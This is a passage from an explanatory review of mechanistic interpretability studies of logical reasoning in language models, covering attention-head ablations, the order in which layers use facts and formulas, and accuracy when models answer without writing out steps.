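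Gemma-2-27B, which also had to handle "and", had additional heads that responded to the words "and" and "or". Changing one word to the other showed that these heads affected the answer. The larger model also did more of its computation in parallel.

Tiny three-layer networks trained only on this task were almost always right, but their computation didn't divide into separate stages as the larger models' did. They also started computing an answer before the question appeared, while the larger models mostly started afterward. A circuit found in a small, specially trained network may therefore be a poor guide to how a general language model works.

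These problems state only true facts, with no liars or suppositions, and each question can be answered with one rule. The researchers left longer chains of rules to future work.

### More rules and two steps

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 11 logical rules and two-step problems. A one-step problem might give A as true, B as false and C = (not A or not B). The model has to answer immediately whether C is "True" or "False".

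Researchers tested four models by disabling parts of the network or by copying activations between two versions of a problem with opposite answers. The facts mattered most in the early layers, the formula in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. This order held in all four models, and it also held when the formula came before the facts. On harder problems, the late layers depended more on the facts, perhaps because the network had to use them again.

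They also identified three kinds of attention head, which mark boundaries in the text, gather information within a part of the problem, and retrieve facts. At the largest setting, disabling the top heads of all three kinds reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0%, close to chance. Disabling other heads at random did not reduce its accuracy.

The result was less clear in the other model families. Mistral-7B did much worse even when the researchers disabled heads at random, and in Llama 3.1 8B it made little difference which kind they disabled. The heads may have distinct roles only in Qwen3, or the method may be too crude to detect those roles in the other models.

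The analysis also covers only problems that a model solved in both versions, so it can't explain how models fail. These were about 75% of the problems for the Qwen3 models and 35% to 40% for the others when the facts came first. A model that guessed at random would solve both versions a quarter of the time, so some of the weaker models' successes may be luck.

### Answers without written steps

The same study gives accuracy for immediate answers to these short logic problems. Guessing would score about 50%.

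| Model | Facts first | Formula first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 60.3% |

The Qwen3 models lost about 13 points when the formula came before the facts, although the logic was identical. This is likely because a network processes text from left to right, so it can evaluate the formula while reading it only if it has already read the facts. Otherwise, it can't start until it reaches the facts, which leaves fewer tokens for the evaluation.

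These problems need one or two steps, but larger puzzles, such as the hard zebra puzzles in the previous section, need many more. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) sets out a theoretical limit on what a network can do in a single pass through its layers. The limit also applies to models that have learned to skip written steps and to models given meaningless filler tokens as extra room to compute. On tasks below the limit, a written chain does not let the network do anything it could not do without one.

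Writing out steps may also change how a network represents a problem. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on Mystery BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle with misleading names for the moves. Models without reasoning training solve almost none of these puzzles. The study's hypothesis is that a reasoning model gradually attaches new meanings to the names as it writes.

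A model can also work through a puzzle in stages without writing out any steps. The GPT-4o mini trained only on answers to eight-character puzzles listed the types of all eight characters in each answer. It wrote the list one token at a time, so it could use the types it had already given to work out the rest. The list is therefore a very short chain of thought, though the model can't correct an early mistake in it. Asking for the type of one randomly chosen character would show how much the model can work out before it writes anything.
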